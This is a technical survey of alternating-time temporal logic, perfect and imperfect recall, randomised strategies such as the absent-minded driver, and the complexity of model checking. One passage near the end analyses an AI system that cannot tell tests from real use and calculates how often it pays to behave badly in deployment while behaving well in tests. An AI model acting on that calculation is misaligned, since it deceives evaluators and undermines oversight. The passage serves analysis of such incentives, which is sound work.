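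Under the history-based semantics, the guesser considers no other history possible after q0 q1 q2, because it could tell q1 from q1'. Picking left wins, so ⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is true. The same reasoning applies after q0 q1' q2'. If the guesser then picks the correct shell, ⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is true at every step of play, including after the win. The guesser would lose this ability by picking the wrong shell, but the shuffler has no strategy that forces that choice, so ⟨⟨s⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is false at q0.

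If play *starts* at q2, the guesser has seen nothing, and ⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is false there under both semantics. A modeller using the history-based semantics must therefore specify where play begins as well as the current state.

### Where the two semantics agree

With perfect information, every ATL\* formula has the same truth value at the start of play under both semantics. If a group at the end of a history h has a strategy that works from the last state of h, it can use that strategy after h by ignoring everything earlier. Conversely, if it has a strategy that works after h, it can use that strategy from the last state alone by acting as if h had happened. The possible futures are the same in both cases. One can extend this argument to formulas with any amount of nesting by starting with the innermost ability formulas and working outwards.

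The semantics also agree for objective ability under imperfect information. Bulling and colleagues find this surprising because remembering the past changes which strategies count as uniform. Their proof uses the previous section's result that a formula has the same truth value in the tree of histories as in the original game. The choice of semantics makes no difference in the tree.

Objective ability concerns only the paths that continue the actual history h. These paths all share the same past, so remembering it cannot help an agent tell them apart. The strategies that are uniform after h therefore match those that are uniform from the last state of h. In the shell game, "pick left" wins from q2 whether or not the guesser remembers anything, so ⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is true there under both semantics.

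The two semantics would no longer agree if knowledge operators were added. K_g left is false at q2 alone but true after the history q0 q1 q2. Subjective ability already involves knowledge, so the shell game is enough to distinguish them. The result does not depend on the kind of group knowledge, because the formula mentions only the abilities of single agents.

### What each semantics can express

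For subjective ability, Bulling and colleagues prove that each semantics can express properties of games that the other cannot. One half of the proof uses two almost identical one-player games. Each has two possible starting states, a0 and b0, which the player can tell apart. Play moves automatically from a0 to a1 or from b0 to b1. The player then chooses between two actions, one that wins at a1 and one that wins at b1. She can tell a1 from b1 in the first game but not in the second.

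Under the standard semantics, the formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X⟨⟨1⟩⟩X win, where 1 is the player, is true at a0 in the first game. It is false at a0 in the second game, because a player who starts afresh at a1 does not know which action wins.

Under the history-based semantics, no ATL\* formula has different truth values at a0 in the two games. A player who reaches a1 remembers starting at a0 and so never considers b1 possible, even in the second game. The standard formula expresses whether the player could still win if she forgot where she started, which no formula can express under the history-based semantics.

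The other half of the proof needs larger games with two players. Player 2 can tell the starting states apart in only one of the games, and needs to know where play started to choose the right action later. Under the history-based semantics, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X⟨⟨2⟩⟩X win is true only in that game.

Standard formulas could also reveal the difference in simpler games. For example, the strategy in ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F win is chosen at the start, so it can use what player 2 saw there. Bulling and colleagues therefore add moves that let the two players win together even if player 2 does not know where play started, along with other options that ensure player 2 alone cannot prevent a win. With these additions, no standard formula distinguishes the games.

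### Which principles become valid

Every formula that is valid under the standard subjective semantics is also valid under the history-based one. Evaluating a formula in a game under the history-based semantics gives the same result as evaluating it under the standard semantics in the game's tree of histories, with further trees for any other starting states the agents consider possible. This collection of trees is itself a game, so a formula that is true in all games under the standard semantics is true in it.

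To show that the converse fails, Bulling and colleagues use the formula

⟨⟨a⟩⟩G p → ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩G p.

It means that if a can keep p true forever, a can still do so after at least one possible next step. They claim this is valid when agents keep their memories, but another of their examples refutes it, the one-player game in which the player forgets whether she chose α, which leads to q2, or β, which leads to q3 and then q5.

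Let p be true everywhere except q5. The player can keep p true by choosing α. But after q1 q2 she considers q1 q3 possible, and from there p will become false. The same is true after q1 q3. So whichever step comes next, she no longer has the ability to keep p true. The proof overlooks that the player may not know, one step later, that she has followed her strategy.

Their conclusion is still correct, because a version of the recall axiom can replace the formula:

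K_a⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X p → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X K_a p

If a knows that p will be true at the next step whatever anyone does, then a will know p at that step whatever anyone does. This principle can be written in ATL because K_a φ is equivalent to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(φ U φ). It is valid under the history-based semantics for the same reason as the original axiom. Under the standard semantics, it fails at q1 in the shell game when p is "left", just as the original axiom fails for a guesser without memory.

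### The decomposition principle

The previous section noted that decomposition fails for subjective ability:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p → p ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p

In the shell game it fails at q1, where the guesser can guarantee a win but has not won yet. This is because ⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is false at q2 under the standard semantics, even though the guesser is then halfway through a winning strategy.

If the guesser keeps the memory of q1, this counterexample disappears, but decomposition is still not valid. In the one-player game, the player at q1 can guarantee a win by choosing α. But Bulling and colleagues point out that ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X⟨⟨1⟩⟩X win is false at q1, since after the history q1 q2 she cannot rule out the history q1 q3. For the same reason, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win is false.

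Recording actions would solve the problem in this game, but a second difficulty remains. *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev, 2010) uses an earlier history-based semantics in which agents remember their own actions. It observes that a strategy may reach its goal at different times on paths that look the same to the agent, so the agent can be sure of success without being able to tell when it happens.

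Suppose a light in another room flashes exactly once, either now or at the next step, and agent a cannot see it. The light flashes whatever a does, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F flash is true now. Suppose the flash comes at the next step. At that step, a considers it possible that the light has already flashed and will never flash again, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F flash is false. Decomposition therefore fails, even though a has forgotten nothing.

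These are the only two obstacles for a single agent. Suppose that agent a remembers its own actions and always knows whether p is true. Suppose also that p is false now and that a has a strategy that guarantees F p. After a takes the first step of this strategy, every history it considers possible is one it considered possible before, extended by that action. p was false at the end of all those earlier histories, so the rest of the strategy still guarantees F p. The agent can continue with it, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p remains true.

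### What members keep when a group disbands

Agents can work in one group and then in another, so a semantics with memory must also specify whether they keep what they learned from their teammates. In Dima and colleagues' logic, a group chooses its actions using its members' pooled information. If the members told each other what they had seen, each would still have that information in later groups.

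To avoid this, Dima and colleagues imagine a supervisor who receives all the members' observations and tells each member only what to do. When the group disbands, its members remember their own observations and actions, but not those of their teammates. This is an assumption about the system, and a modeller whose agents talk to each other would need a different one.

### The case for each semantics

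The standard semantics comes from CTL\*, the temporal logic that ATL\* extends. Its designers assumed that what a program can do next depends only on its current state. Truth is then a property of states, which makes evaluation compositional: one can replace an inner formula with a new atom, as in the fixed-point argument. This does not work for subjective ability with memory, since ⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is true after q0 q1 q2 but false if play starts at q2. The new atom would have to be true or false at histories instead of states.

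The standard semantics does describe some systems correctly. For example, if the robot footballer b switches on only when the ball reaches it, b has no earlier observations to use.

The objection is that the current state of a game does not determine what players with perfect recall know. As a result, under the standard semantics, an agent may be able to guarantee that p holds at the next step without knowing p at that step. Bulling and colleagues think a logic of perfect recall should rule this out. For example, at q1, ⟨⟨g⟩⟩X left is true but ⟨⟨g⟩⟩X K_g left is false.

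The history-based semantics gives the right result in this case, but not in the similar case in the one-player game. It therefore models agents' memory of their observations better than their memory of their own actions.

An agent that keeps its memories can still change its plans. Suppose Alice has a cake that she can eat once. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X eat, which means she can keep her ability to eat it forever, is true under both semantics. She keeps the ability by never eating the cake, and at each moment the inner operator lets her consider a different strategy.

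Some logics avoid this by keeping an agent's chosen strategy in force for the inner formula. Bulling and colleagues show that committing to a strategy does not restore lost observations. In their example, the shuffler can swap the shells just as the guesser picks. If the shuffler commits to not swapping them, a guesser who remembers where the ball went can win, but a guesser whose memory starts at q2 still cannot.

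### Preventing coercion in an election

The choice of semantics can determine whether a system meets its specification. In an example from Bulling and colleagues, a voter v votes for candidate 1 or candidate 2. On leaving the polling station, she either gives a coercer c proof of her vote or refuses to. The coercer then decides whether to punish her. He favours candidate 1, and this formula means that he is able to coerce her:

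⟨⟨c⟩⟩G(end → (punished ↔ ¬voted1))

That is, the coercer can ensure that when the election is over, he has punished the voter if and only if she did not vote for candidate 1. If "coerce" abbreviates this formula, the specification ⟨⟨v⟩⟩G ¬coerce means that the voter can always prevent coercion.

In this simple game the specification is true under both semantics. The voter can refuse to provide proof, and the coercer then never learns how she voted, so he has nothing useful to remember.

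The two semantics would also give the same result if the coercer got a brief look at full proof, because G covers every moment, including when he sees the proof. At that moment he can plan the right response under either semantics, so the specification is false if the voter cannot prevent him from looking. The semantics can give different results when he has to combine information that he sees at different times.

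In a variation, the voter gets a receipt that shows only a number. The coercer sees the number as the voter leaves, and the voter then puts the receipt away. The election authority may publish a list that shows the vote for each number and always contains votes for both candidates. With or without the list, the coercer must then decide whether to punish the voter.

When the coercer sees the receipt, he cannot yet guarantee the right punishment, because the authority might not publish the list. If it does, a coercer who remembers the number can look up the voter's choice. Under the history-based semantics, "coerce" is then true, and the specification is false because the voter cannot stop the authority from publishing.

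Under the standard semantics, the coercer has forgotten the number when he looks at the list and considers both votes possible. He cannot tell how she voted from what he sees at any single moment, so "coerce" is never true and the specification is true. A designer who relied on this result would approve a voting system that fails against any coercer who can remember a number.

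## Randomised choice when the past is forgotten

Nearly all the strategies so far prescribe one action in each situation. Players may also choose at random, for instance to stop an opponent from predicting their actions. They can randomise once for the whole game or separately at each decision, and the two methods can give different results for players who forget.

### Mixed and behavioural strategies

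A pure strategy prescribes one action at each of a player's information sets. With a *mixed strategy*, the player picks a pure strategy at random before play begins and then follows it. With a *behavioural strategy*, she randomises separately every time she moves, using fixed probabilities for each information set.

Suppose a player picks left or right twice. Tossing one coin to decide between "left both times" and "right both times" is a mixed strategy. If she remembers her first pick, she can get the same effect with a behavioural strategy, by tossing a coin for the first pick and then repeating it. Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can always replace a mixed strategy with an equivalent behavioural one. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states his theorem as follows: if a player has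 perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that contributes the same amount to the probability of each complete play, and vice versa. Each complete play is therefore equally likely under either strategy, whatever strategies the opponents use.

To turn a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, say that a pure strategy *allows* an information set I if it prescribes every action the player must take to get there. Let P be the probability that the mixed strategy gives to a set of pure strategies. At I, the behavioural strategy chooses action α with probability

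P(allows I and prescribes α at I) / P(allows I).

If the denominator is zero, the player never reaches I, and any probabilities will do.

Suppose that in a complete play the player passes through I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ and takes actions α₁, α₂, …, αₙ. Her contribution under the behavioural strategy is the product of n such fractions. By perfect recall, every point in I₂ has the same list of earlier information sets and actions, so a pure strategy allows I₂ exactly when it allows I₁ and prescribes α₁ there. The numerator of the first fraction therefore equals the denominator of the second, and the same holds for each later pair of consecutive fractions. Everything cancels except the first denominator, which is 1, and the last numerator, which is the probability that the mixed strategy selects a pure strategy prescribing all n actions. This probability is her contribution under the mixed strategy.

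The other direction is easier. Given a behavioural strategy, the player can make all her random draws in advance, one for each information set. This gives a mixed strategy with the same effect, provided no play passes through the same information set twice.

*Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends the theorem to games in which players may be unaware of some possibilities. Its proof also relies on players having the same past experience at all points they cannot tell apart.

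### Matching a forgotten pick

Suppose the player forgets her first pick before she makes the second. She wins if her two picks match and an opponent, who sees neither, fails to guess which side she picked.

With the one-coin mixed strategy, her picks always match and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so she wins with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does. She cannot guarantee more, because an opponent who guesses by tossing a coin is right half the time whenever her picks match.

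A behavioural strategy consists of a probability x of picking left first and a probability y of picking left second. If the opponent guesses "right", she wins with probability xy. If the opponent guesses "left", she wins with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The product of these probabilities is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16 because x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are each at most 1/4. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore at most 1/4. Tossing a fair coin for each pick guarantees exactly 1/4.

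Kuhn's construction fails here because the second information set contains one point that follows a left pick and one that follows a right pick. Both pure strategies in the mixture can reach this set, and the one that prescribes left there has probability one half. The construction therefore makes her second pick left or right with equal probability, whatever she picked first.

If the player and the opponent must both use behavioural strategies, this game has no equilibrium. The player can win at least half the time against any guessing probabilities by always picking the side that the opponent is less likely to guess. But the opponent can limit her chance of winning to at most 1/4 against any behavioural strategy she uses. So for any pair of strategies, at least one of them could do better by switching. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) showed that it is computationally hard even to decide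 whether a game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

The one-coin strategy works only if the player remembers the result of the toss when she makes her second pick, and that result would tell her what her first pick was. For this reason, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, regard behavioural strategies as the natural choice for forgetful players. Mixed strategies make more sense if the "player" is a team. Two teammates who each make one pick can toss a coin together before the game, and neither needs to see the other's pick.

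### The absent-minded driver

Behavioural strategies can also do better than mixed ones. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

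Both junctions belong to one information set, although one comes after the other on the same road. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness. The driver has only two pure strategies, "exit", which earns 0, and "continue", which earns 1. With a mixed strategy, he picks one of these at random while still at the bar, so he earns at most 1 and never gets home.

Suppose instead that he continues with probability q at each junction, randomising afresh each time. He gets home with probability q(1 − q) and reaches the motel with probability q², so he earns on average

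4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6q, which is zero at q = 2/3. The average is then 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

A lone decision maker gains from randomising only if he is absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof of this result, which they credit to Isbell's 1957 work. If no play passes through an information set twice, the expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from each action at that set, weighted by the action probabilities. Always choosing the best action there therefore cannot lower the expected payoff. Repeating this change at each information set in turn gives a pure strategy at least as good as the original randomised one.

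Some games require players to randomise both before and during play. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass (2022) therefore let players choose a behavioural strategy at random before play and then follow it. With these strategies, every finite game has an equilibrium.

### What the driver knows at a junction

Let "first" be an atomic proposition that is true only at the first junction. On the uninformed reading of knowledge, the driver never knows whether it is true. On the informed reading, he knows that he is at the first junction if his strategy is always to exit, because he can then never reach the second. If he sometimes continues, he does not know which junction he is at.

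The absent-minded driver lacks perfect recall in Kuhn's sense, but he may have it in Halpern and colleagues' sense. Their definition counts two successive junctions as a single experience if his local state stays the same from one to the next.

Reaching a junction gives the driver no information, since he was certain to reach one. Yet it seems to give him a reason to change his plan. Suppose he cannot randomise and has decided to continue. He will then pass both junctions, so when he arrives at one, he assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each. Exiting would earn him 2 on average, while continuing would earn him 1. But if he concludes that he would also have exited at the first junction, he must be at the first junction now, where exiting earns 0.

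The conflict remains if he can randomise. Under the plan q = 2/3, he reaches the first junction with probability 1 and the second with probability 2/3. In the long run, 3/5 of his arrivals are at the first junction and 2/5 at the second. If he takes these as his probabilities and considers a new q for this junction and any later one, his average payoff is

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q).

This is 8/5 for his original plan but 9/5 for q = 1/3, so he wants to switch. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is q = 4/9, which is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19, at the bar.

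His valuation of the original plan has also risen from 4/3 to 8/5 without any new information, as Grove and Halpern pointed out in their reply to the paper. It rises because drives that reach both junctions, the only ones that earn anything, count twice in the long-run frequencies. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a note by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, shows that probabilities can shift like this even for someone with no decisions to make.

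One could avoid the double counting by dividing the probability of each drive equally among its junctions. Piccione and Rubinstein consider this rule reasonable too, but show that it leads people to accept bets that lose money on average. Suppose a person passes one checkpoint if a fair coin lands heads and two identical ones if it lands tails. At any checkpoint, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, so she accepts a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If the coin lands tails, she accepts the bet twice and loses $2.

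### Can the driver change his plan?

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that the driver faces different considerations at the bar and on the road, but deny that they conflict. They argue that at a junction he can determine only what he does there, and that he should take his behaviour at the other junction as given and expect it to follow from the same reasoning.

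Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting now earns 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing earns 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. He therefore has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in any one-player problem, an optimal behavioural strategy passes this test.

Itzhak Gilboa treated the driver as two separate agents, either of whom may be the first to reach a junction. Their game has an equilibrium in which both continue with probability 2/3. It also has one in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, which earns 2 on average. The driver has no strategy that earns this much, so the two-agent game does not exactly match his problem.

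Piccione and Rubinstein answer their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They accept that the conflict disappears under these assumptions, but see no compelling reason to adopt them. They see no reason why a driver who changes his mind at one junction should not treat this as evidence of what he will do at an identical one.

In his reply, also from 1997, Halpern instead assumes that the driver reconsiders only at the first junction he reaches. The driver then maximises 4q − 3q², just as he did at the bar, so he keeps his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who reviews his plan and confirms it might just as well be at the second junction.

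### What game trees leave unsaid

The second part of Halpern's reply concerns the game tree itself. Consider another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, which Halpern and Pass call the match-nature game. Nature moves left or right with equal probability, and the player sees which. He can stop and earn 2, or go on. If he goes on, he forgets nature's move and has to pick a side:

| Nature's move | He picks left | He picks right |
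|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | −6 |
| Right | −2 | 4 |

The best strategy is to stop if nature moves left, and otherwise to go on and pick right. This earns 3 on average. But if nature does move left, the player would then rather go on and pick left, which earns 3 instead of 2. If he switches strategy whenever this happens, his pick always matches nature's move, and he earns 3.5 on average.

No uniform strategy can do this, because both picks belong to the same information set. The player manages it because he remembers which strategy he is now following, and that tells him how nature moved. Halpern concluded that a player may be able to distinguish two nodes in the same information set. The tree does not specify whether he remembers his strategy or may change it.

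The same is true of the driver. If he could adopt a new rule at the first junction and remember it at the second, he could tell from the change which junction he was at. He could set out intending to continue, switch to "exit" as he passed the first junction, and get home every time. A driver who cannot tell the junctions apart cannot carry a new rule from one to the other, which supports Aumann and colleagues' view that he controls only his present action.

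Forgetting one's strategy can also lower a player's payoff. In the match-nature game, a player who forgets his strategy can work out the best one again when he has to pick a side. Halpern and Pass make the two sides symmetrical by changing the payoffs after nature moves right, so that picking left gives −6 and picking right gives 3. There are now two best strategies, each worth 2.5. A player who cannot remember which one he chose doesn't know which side to pick, and may prefer to stop whichever way nature moves, which guarantees him 2.

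Halpern's remedy is to use the tree only for the possible moves and to describe the player's information with runs and local states. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* adopts this approach, in which a strategy assigns actions to local states instead of information sets. A modeller can then choose whether to include the current strategy in the local state, and K_a φ has a definite truth value either way. Piccione and Rubinstein noted that, of the replies published with their paper, only Halpern's tried to enrich the standard model.

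### Computing the best strategy

The driver's average payoff, 4q − 3q², is a polynomial in q, the probability he chooses. The same holds for any decision problem with finitely many plays, because the probability of each play is a product of the probabilities of its actions. With absentmindedness, the same probability appears more than once in a product, which produces squares and higher powers.

Conversely, *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) and *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) show how to turn any polynomial into a decision problem. An example is 2x²y − 3xyz, where each variable lies between 0 and 1. Chance selects one of the two terms with equal probability. For the first term, the player visits information set x twice and y once, and earns 4 if she continues every time. For the second, she visits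 x, y and z once each, and loses 6 if she continues every time. All other plays earn 0. If each variable is the probability that she continues at that information set, her average payoff equals the polynomial.

Finding the best strategy is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials, and even getting within a small fixed margin of the best payoff is NP-hard. The problem can also be hard without absentmindedness. Some pure strategy is then optimal, but the number of pure strategies can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

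Carminati and colleagues study two-player zero-sum games in which players always know how many moves have passed. If both players can forget, finding the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff is Δ₂ᵖ-complete for mixed strategies. For behavioural strategies it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most researchers believe is harder. With perfect recall, such games are solvable in polynomial time.

Carminati and colleagues also show how to convert these games into equivalent ones with perfect recall. The conversion can make the game exponentially larger, but a compact version stays manageable when players can forget only a little.

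Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, settle for strategies that the player cannot improve by deviating at a single moment. Aumann and colleagues applied the same test to the driver, and it amounts to checking the slope of the polynomial. Exiting earns the driver as much as continuing exactly when 4 − 6q = 0.

A strategy can pass the test without being optimal. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, an AI system cannot tell whether it is in a test or in real use. It faces a first test with probability 4/5 and, if it behaves well in that test, a second with probability 4/5. Behaving badly in a test ends the game with a payoff of 0. In real use, the system earns 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well.

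If it always behaves badly, it earns 10 × 1/5 = 2 on average. Behaving well just once would lower this to 1.8, so always behaving badly passes the test. But behaving well about 55 per cent of the time earns about 2.43.

Tewolde and colleagues compared algorithms on 61 decision problems, some with millions of nodes. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for a provably optimal strategy. The other algorithms look for a strategy that passes the single-deviation test. Gradient descent and its variant AMSGrad repeatedly adjust the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff. Regret matching⁺ favours actions that would have done better in earlier rounds than the player's strategy did.

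| Method | Problems on which it finished | Problems on which it found the best value of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching⁺ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Most runs had a four-hour limit. On one testing problem with about four million nodes, gradient descent took 45 minutes and regret matching⁺ took seven, and both reached the same value. However, the researchers constructed problems on which these faster methods end up arbitrarily far below the best payoff.

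Zheng and colleagues use a method that can prove a strategy optimal. To show that no strategy earns more than some amount, one can write the difference between that amount and the payoff as a sum of squares, which is never negative. For the driver,

4/3 − (4q − 3q²) = 3(q − 2/3)².

The right-hand side is zero only at q = 2/3, so that is the best choice. In larger problems, the sum must also include terms for the limits on the probabilities, and a computer searches for such a sum using polynomials of increasing degree. Without absentmindedness, a version of this search always finds the best payoff by a stage that depends only on the number of information sets.

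In their experiments on random problems with two to six information sets, gradient descent reached the proven optimum from 71 to 88 per cent of its starting points, depending on the size of the problem. The sum-of-squares method found it every time, but its running time rises steeply with the number of information sets. For polynomials of degree 4, it took 0.02 seconds with two information sets and about 44 minutes with nine.

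Gradient descent would be enough if the payoff were always concave, like the driver's, because any peak of a concave curve is its highest point. But Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* that checking for concavity is NP-hard in general.

### Choosing to forget

All these players forget involuntarily. Schlegel and Sun model a player who has perfect recall but can choose to give some of it up. They add an imaginary pill, X, to an ordinary game. The player can take it once, before any of their moves, and the other players see them take it. Afterwards the player remembers having taken the pill but can no longer distinguish certain histories. The pill can only merge information sets, and the player never recovers what they forget.

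A player alone would gain nothing from the pill, since they could act the same way without it by ignoring what it would make them forget. The pill helps by changing how other people act, because they can see that the player will be unable to use the forgotten information. Schlegel and Sun's information buyer benefits because the seller is then willing to let him inspect the goods. They suggest that the pill could also help in bargaining, because a negotiator who has forgotten earlier offers cannot use them to build a reputation for toughness, which might otherwise delay an agreement.

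## The cost of checking knowledge and ability under perfect recall

Model checking means deciding whether a given formula is true at the start of play in a given finite system. For formulas of epistemic and strategic logic, memory is usually what makes this hard. When players randomise, by contrast, forgetting makes the best strategy hard to compute.

If agents have no memory, a computer can check a formula state by state. With perfect recall, a formula's truth can depend on the whole history, and there are infinitely many histories. A procedure that always finishes therefore needs a finite summary of each history that keeps everything relevant to the formula.

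### Tracking the states an agent considers possible

For a formula like K_g left, a short summary is enough: the current state and, for each agent, the set of states that could be the current one given everything the agent has observed. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano (2024), in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, call this set an information set. This report uses *possibility set* instead, to avoid confusion with the information sets of game trees.

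An agent with a clock can update its possibility set at each step without looking back at the history. It takes the successors of the states in the old set and keeps those that look the same to it as the current state. The table shows these updates for two guessers in the shell game, one who watches the shuffler place the ball and one who looks away until the shells are closed.

| History | Guesser who watches | Guesser who looks away |
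|---|---|---|
| q0 | {q0} | {q0} |
| q0 q1 | {q1} | {q1, q1'} |
| q0 q1 q2 | {q2} | {q2, q2'} |
| q0 q1 q2 q3 | {q3} | {q3} |

In the third row, q2 and q2' look the same to both guessers. But q2' is not a successor of q1, so it never enters the first guesser's set. K_g left is true when "left" is true at every state in the set, so after q0 q1 q2 only the first guesser knows where the ball is.

The *powerset model* is a new system that stores the agents' memories in its states, each of which combines a state of the original system with one possibility set per agent. Bozzelli and colleagues prove that a formula of alternation depth at most 1 has the same truth value in the powerset model without memory as in the original system with perfect recall.

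A powerset model can be exponentially larger than the original system. For a system with m states and n agents, it can have as many as m × 2ᵐⁿ states. The shell game has seven states and two agents, so the limit is 7 × 2¹⁴ = 114,688. If the guesser watches, play can reach only seven of them, because both players' sets then always contain a single state.

An agent without a clock needs a different update rule, since the system may change without the agent noticing. The set of states it considers possible changes only when its observation changes, and must include every state the system could have reached through unnoticed steps. For the agent in a room away from the lamp, the set contains both "off" and "on" from the beginning.

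### Why each switch between agents adds a layer

Possibility sets are not enough to evaluate nested knowledge. Suppose the guesser may either watch the ball or look away, and play has reached q2. The shuffler placed the ball, so his possibility set is {q2} whatever the guesser did. But K_s K_g left, which means that the shuffler knows that the guesser knows the ball is on the left, is true if he saw her watching and false if he saw her look away or could not see which she did.

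To separate these cases, the shuffler's set has to pair each state with the possibility set that the guesser might have there:

- If he saw her watching, it is {(q2, {q2})}.
- If he saw her look away, it is {(q2, {q2, q2'})}.
- If he could not see which she did, it contains both pairs.

A formula such as K_g K_s K_g left would require sets of sets of sets. Repeating the same agent's operator adds no further layer.

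The general procedure removes one layer of knowledge operators at a time. To check K_s K_g left, one first builds the powerset model and adds a new atom, r, to each state where K_g left is true. The formula then becomes K_s r, which has alternation depth 1, and one repeats the construction on the marked model. Each round can make the model exponentially larger.

### How much space the check needs

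Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the size n of the input. A problem is in polynomial space if the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of n, although the computation may take exponentially long. Exponential space allows the memory to grow like 2ⁿ, doubly exponential space like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and so on. For n = 4, these expressions equal 16 and 65,536, and one more exponential gives a number with 19,729 digits. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, so no general method can do substantially better.

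Bozzelli and colleagues prove that, with perfect recall, checking formulas of knowledge and time with alternation depth at most k is complete for (k−1)-fold exponential space, with or without a clock. Earlier work had shown that the complexity rises with alternation, but exactly how fast had been an open question for 20 years until this result settled it. If the depth has no limit, the problem is *non-elementary*, meaning that no fixed number of exponentials is enough. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring systems as they run, attributes this to the repeated powerset construction.

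At depth 1, the problem can be solved in polynomial space because the algorithm never builds the exponentially large model on which the method is based. To find out whether some path meets a condition, it guesses the path one step at a time and stores only the current state and the current possibility sets. Guessing does not change which problems can be solved in polynomial space. If a suitable path exists, then so does one that eventually repeats a loop, so the algorithm can stop after exponentially many steps. A counter for those steps needs only polynomially many bits.

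The proof that greater depth makes checking harder uses a tiling puzzle. The task is to cover a grid with coloured tiles so that touching edges match, and the rows are (k−1)-fold exponentially long. In the system that Bozzelli and colleagues construct, a path encodes a tiling cell by cell, with a number for each cell. Checking a column requires finding the cells with the same number in neighbouring rows, but the numbers are too long for the system to store.

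The proof instead uses knowledge operators to compare the numbers. The system can place markers that one of its two agents does not see. That agent considers every placement possible, so K_a φ means φ is true for *all* placements. To compare longer numbers, the proof compares their parts in the same way, which requires switching to the other agent. For each depth, the proof needs only one formula and two agents, so the complexity comes from the size of the system rather than the length of the formula.

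These results cover formulas about the present and future. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, 2026) shows that adding operators for the past raises the complexity of checking at depth 1 from polynomial to exponential space, even with one agent and one knowledge operator. Possibility sets are then no longer enough. In the shell game, when play first reaches q3, a guesser who watched has the set {q3} whichever shell held the ball. But K_g Y left, "the guesser knows that the ball was on the left one step ago", is true if the left shell held the ball and false otherwise. The set must therefore also record which formulas about the past are true in each history the guesser considers possible.

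### Common knowledge, less memory and no learning

Bozzelli and colleagues compare three temporal logics extended with knowledge operators. LTL formulas describe a single path. In CTL, every temporal operator comes directly after "on some path" or "on every path", and CTL\* allows both styles. The table gives the complexity of checking each extended logic.

| Agents | CTL | LTL and CTL\* | With common knowledge |
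|---|---|---|---|
| No memory and no clock | Polynomial time | Polynomial space | Same |
| A clock but no other memory | At most polynomial space | Polynomial space | Same |
| Perfect recall, depth at most k | (k−1)-fold exponential space | (k−1)-fold exponential space | Undecidable |
| Perfect recall, a clock and no learning | At most polynomial space | Polynomial space | Same |

All the entries are exact except the two that read "at most". For those, the best known lower bound is the polynomial hierarchy, which contains problems of the form "is there an x such that for every y there is a z…" with any fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". The conference version of the paper gave polynomial space as the exact complexity for agents with only a clock, but the proof it relied on was later found to establish only the weaker bound.

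The first two rows also cover agents with bounded memory, since a modeller can add their memory to the system's states. If finite-state machines describe the memory, the enlarged system grows exponentially only in the number of agents. If agents remember their last n observations, it grows exponentially in n.

A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The powerset method fails for common knowledge, which requires every finite depth of nesting, because no fixed number of layers of sets is enough. Showing that no other method works requires a separate proof.

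A similar difficulty arises in the framework used for the Hanabi example. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* proves that model checking there is decidable without common knowledge. A formula with limited nesting depends only on the shorter sequences of the form "a knows that b knows a's strategy", so one can restrict the perspective to those. This restriction is not possible with common knowledge, and whether the problem is decidable in that case is still open.

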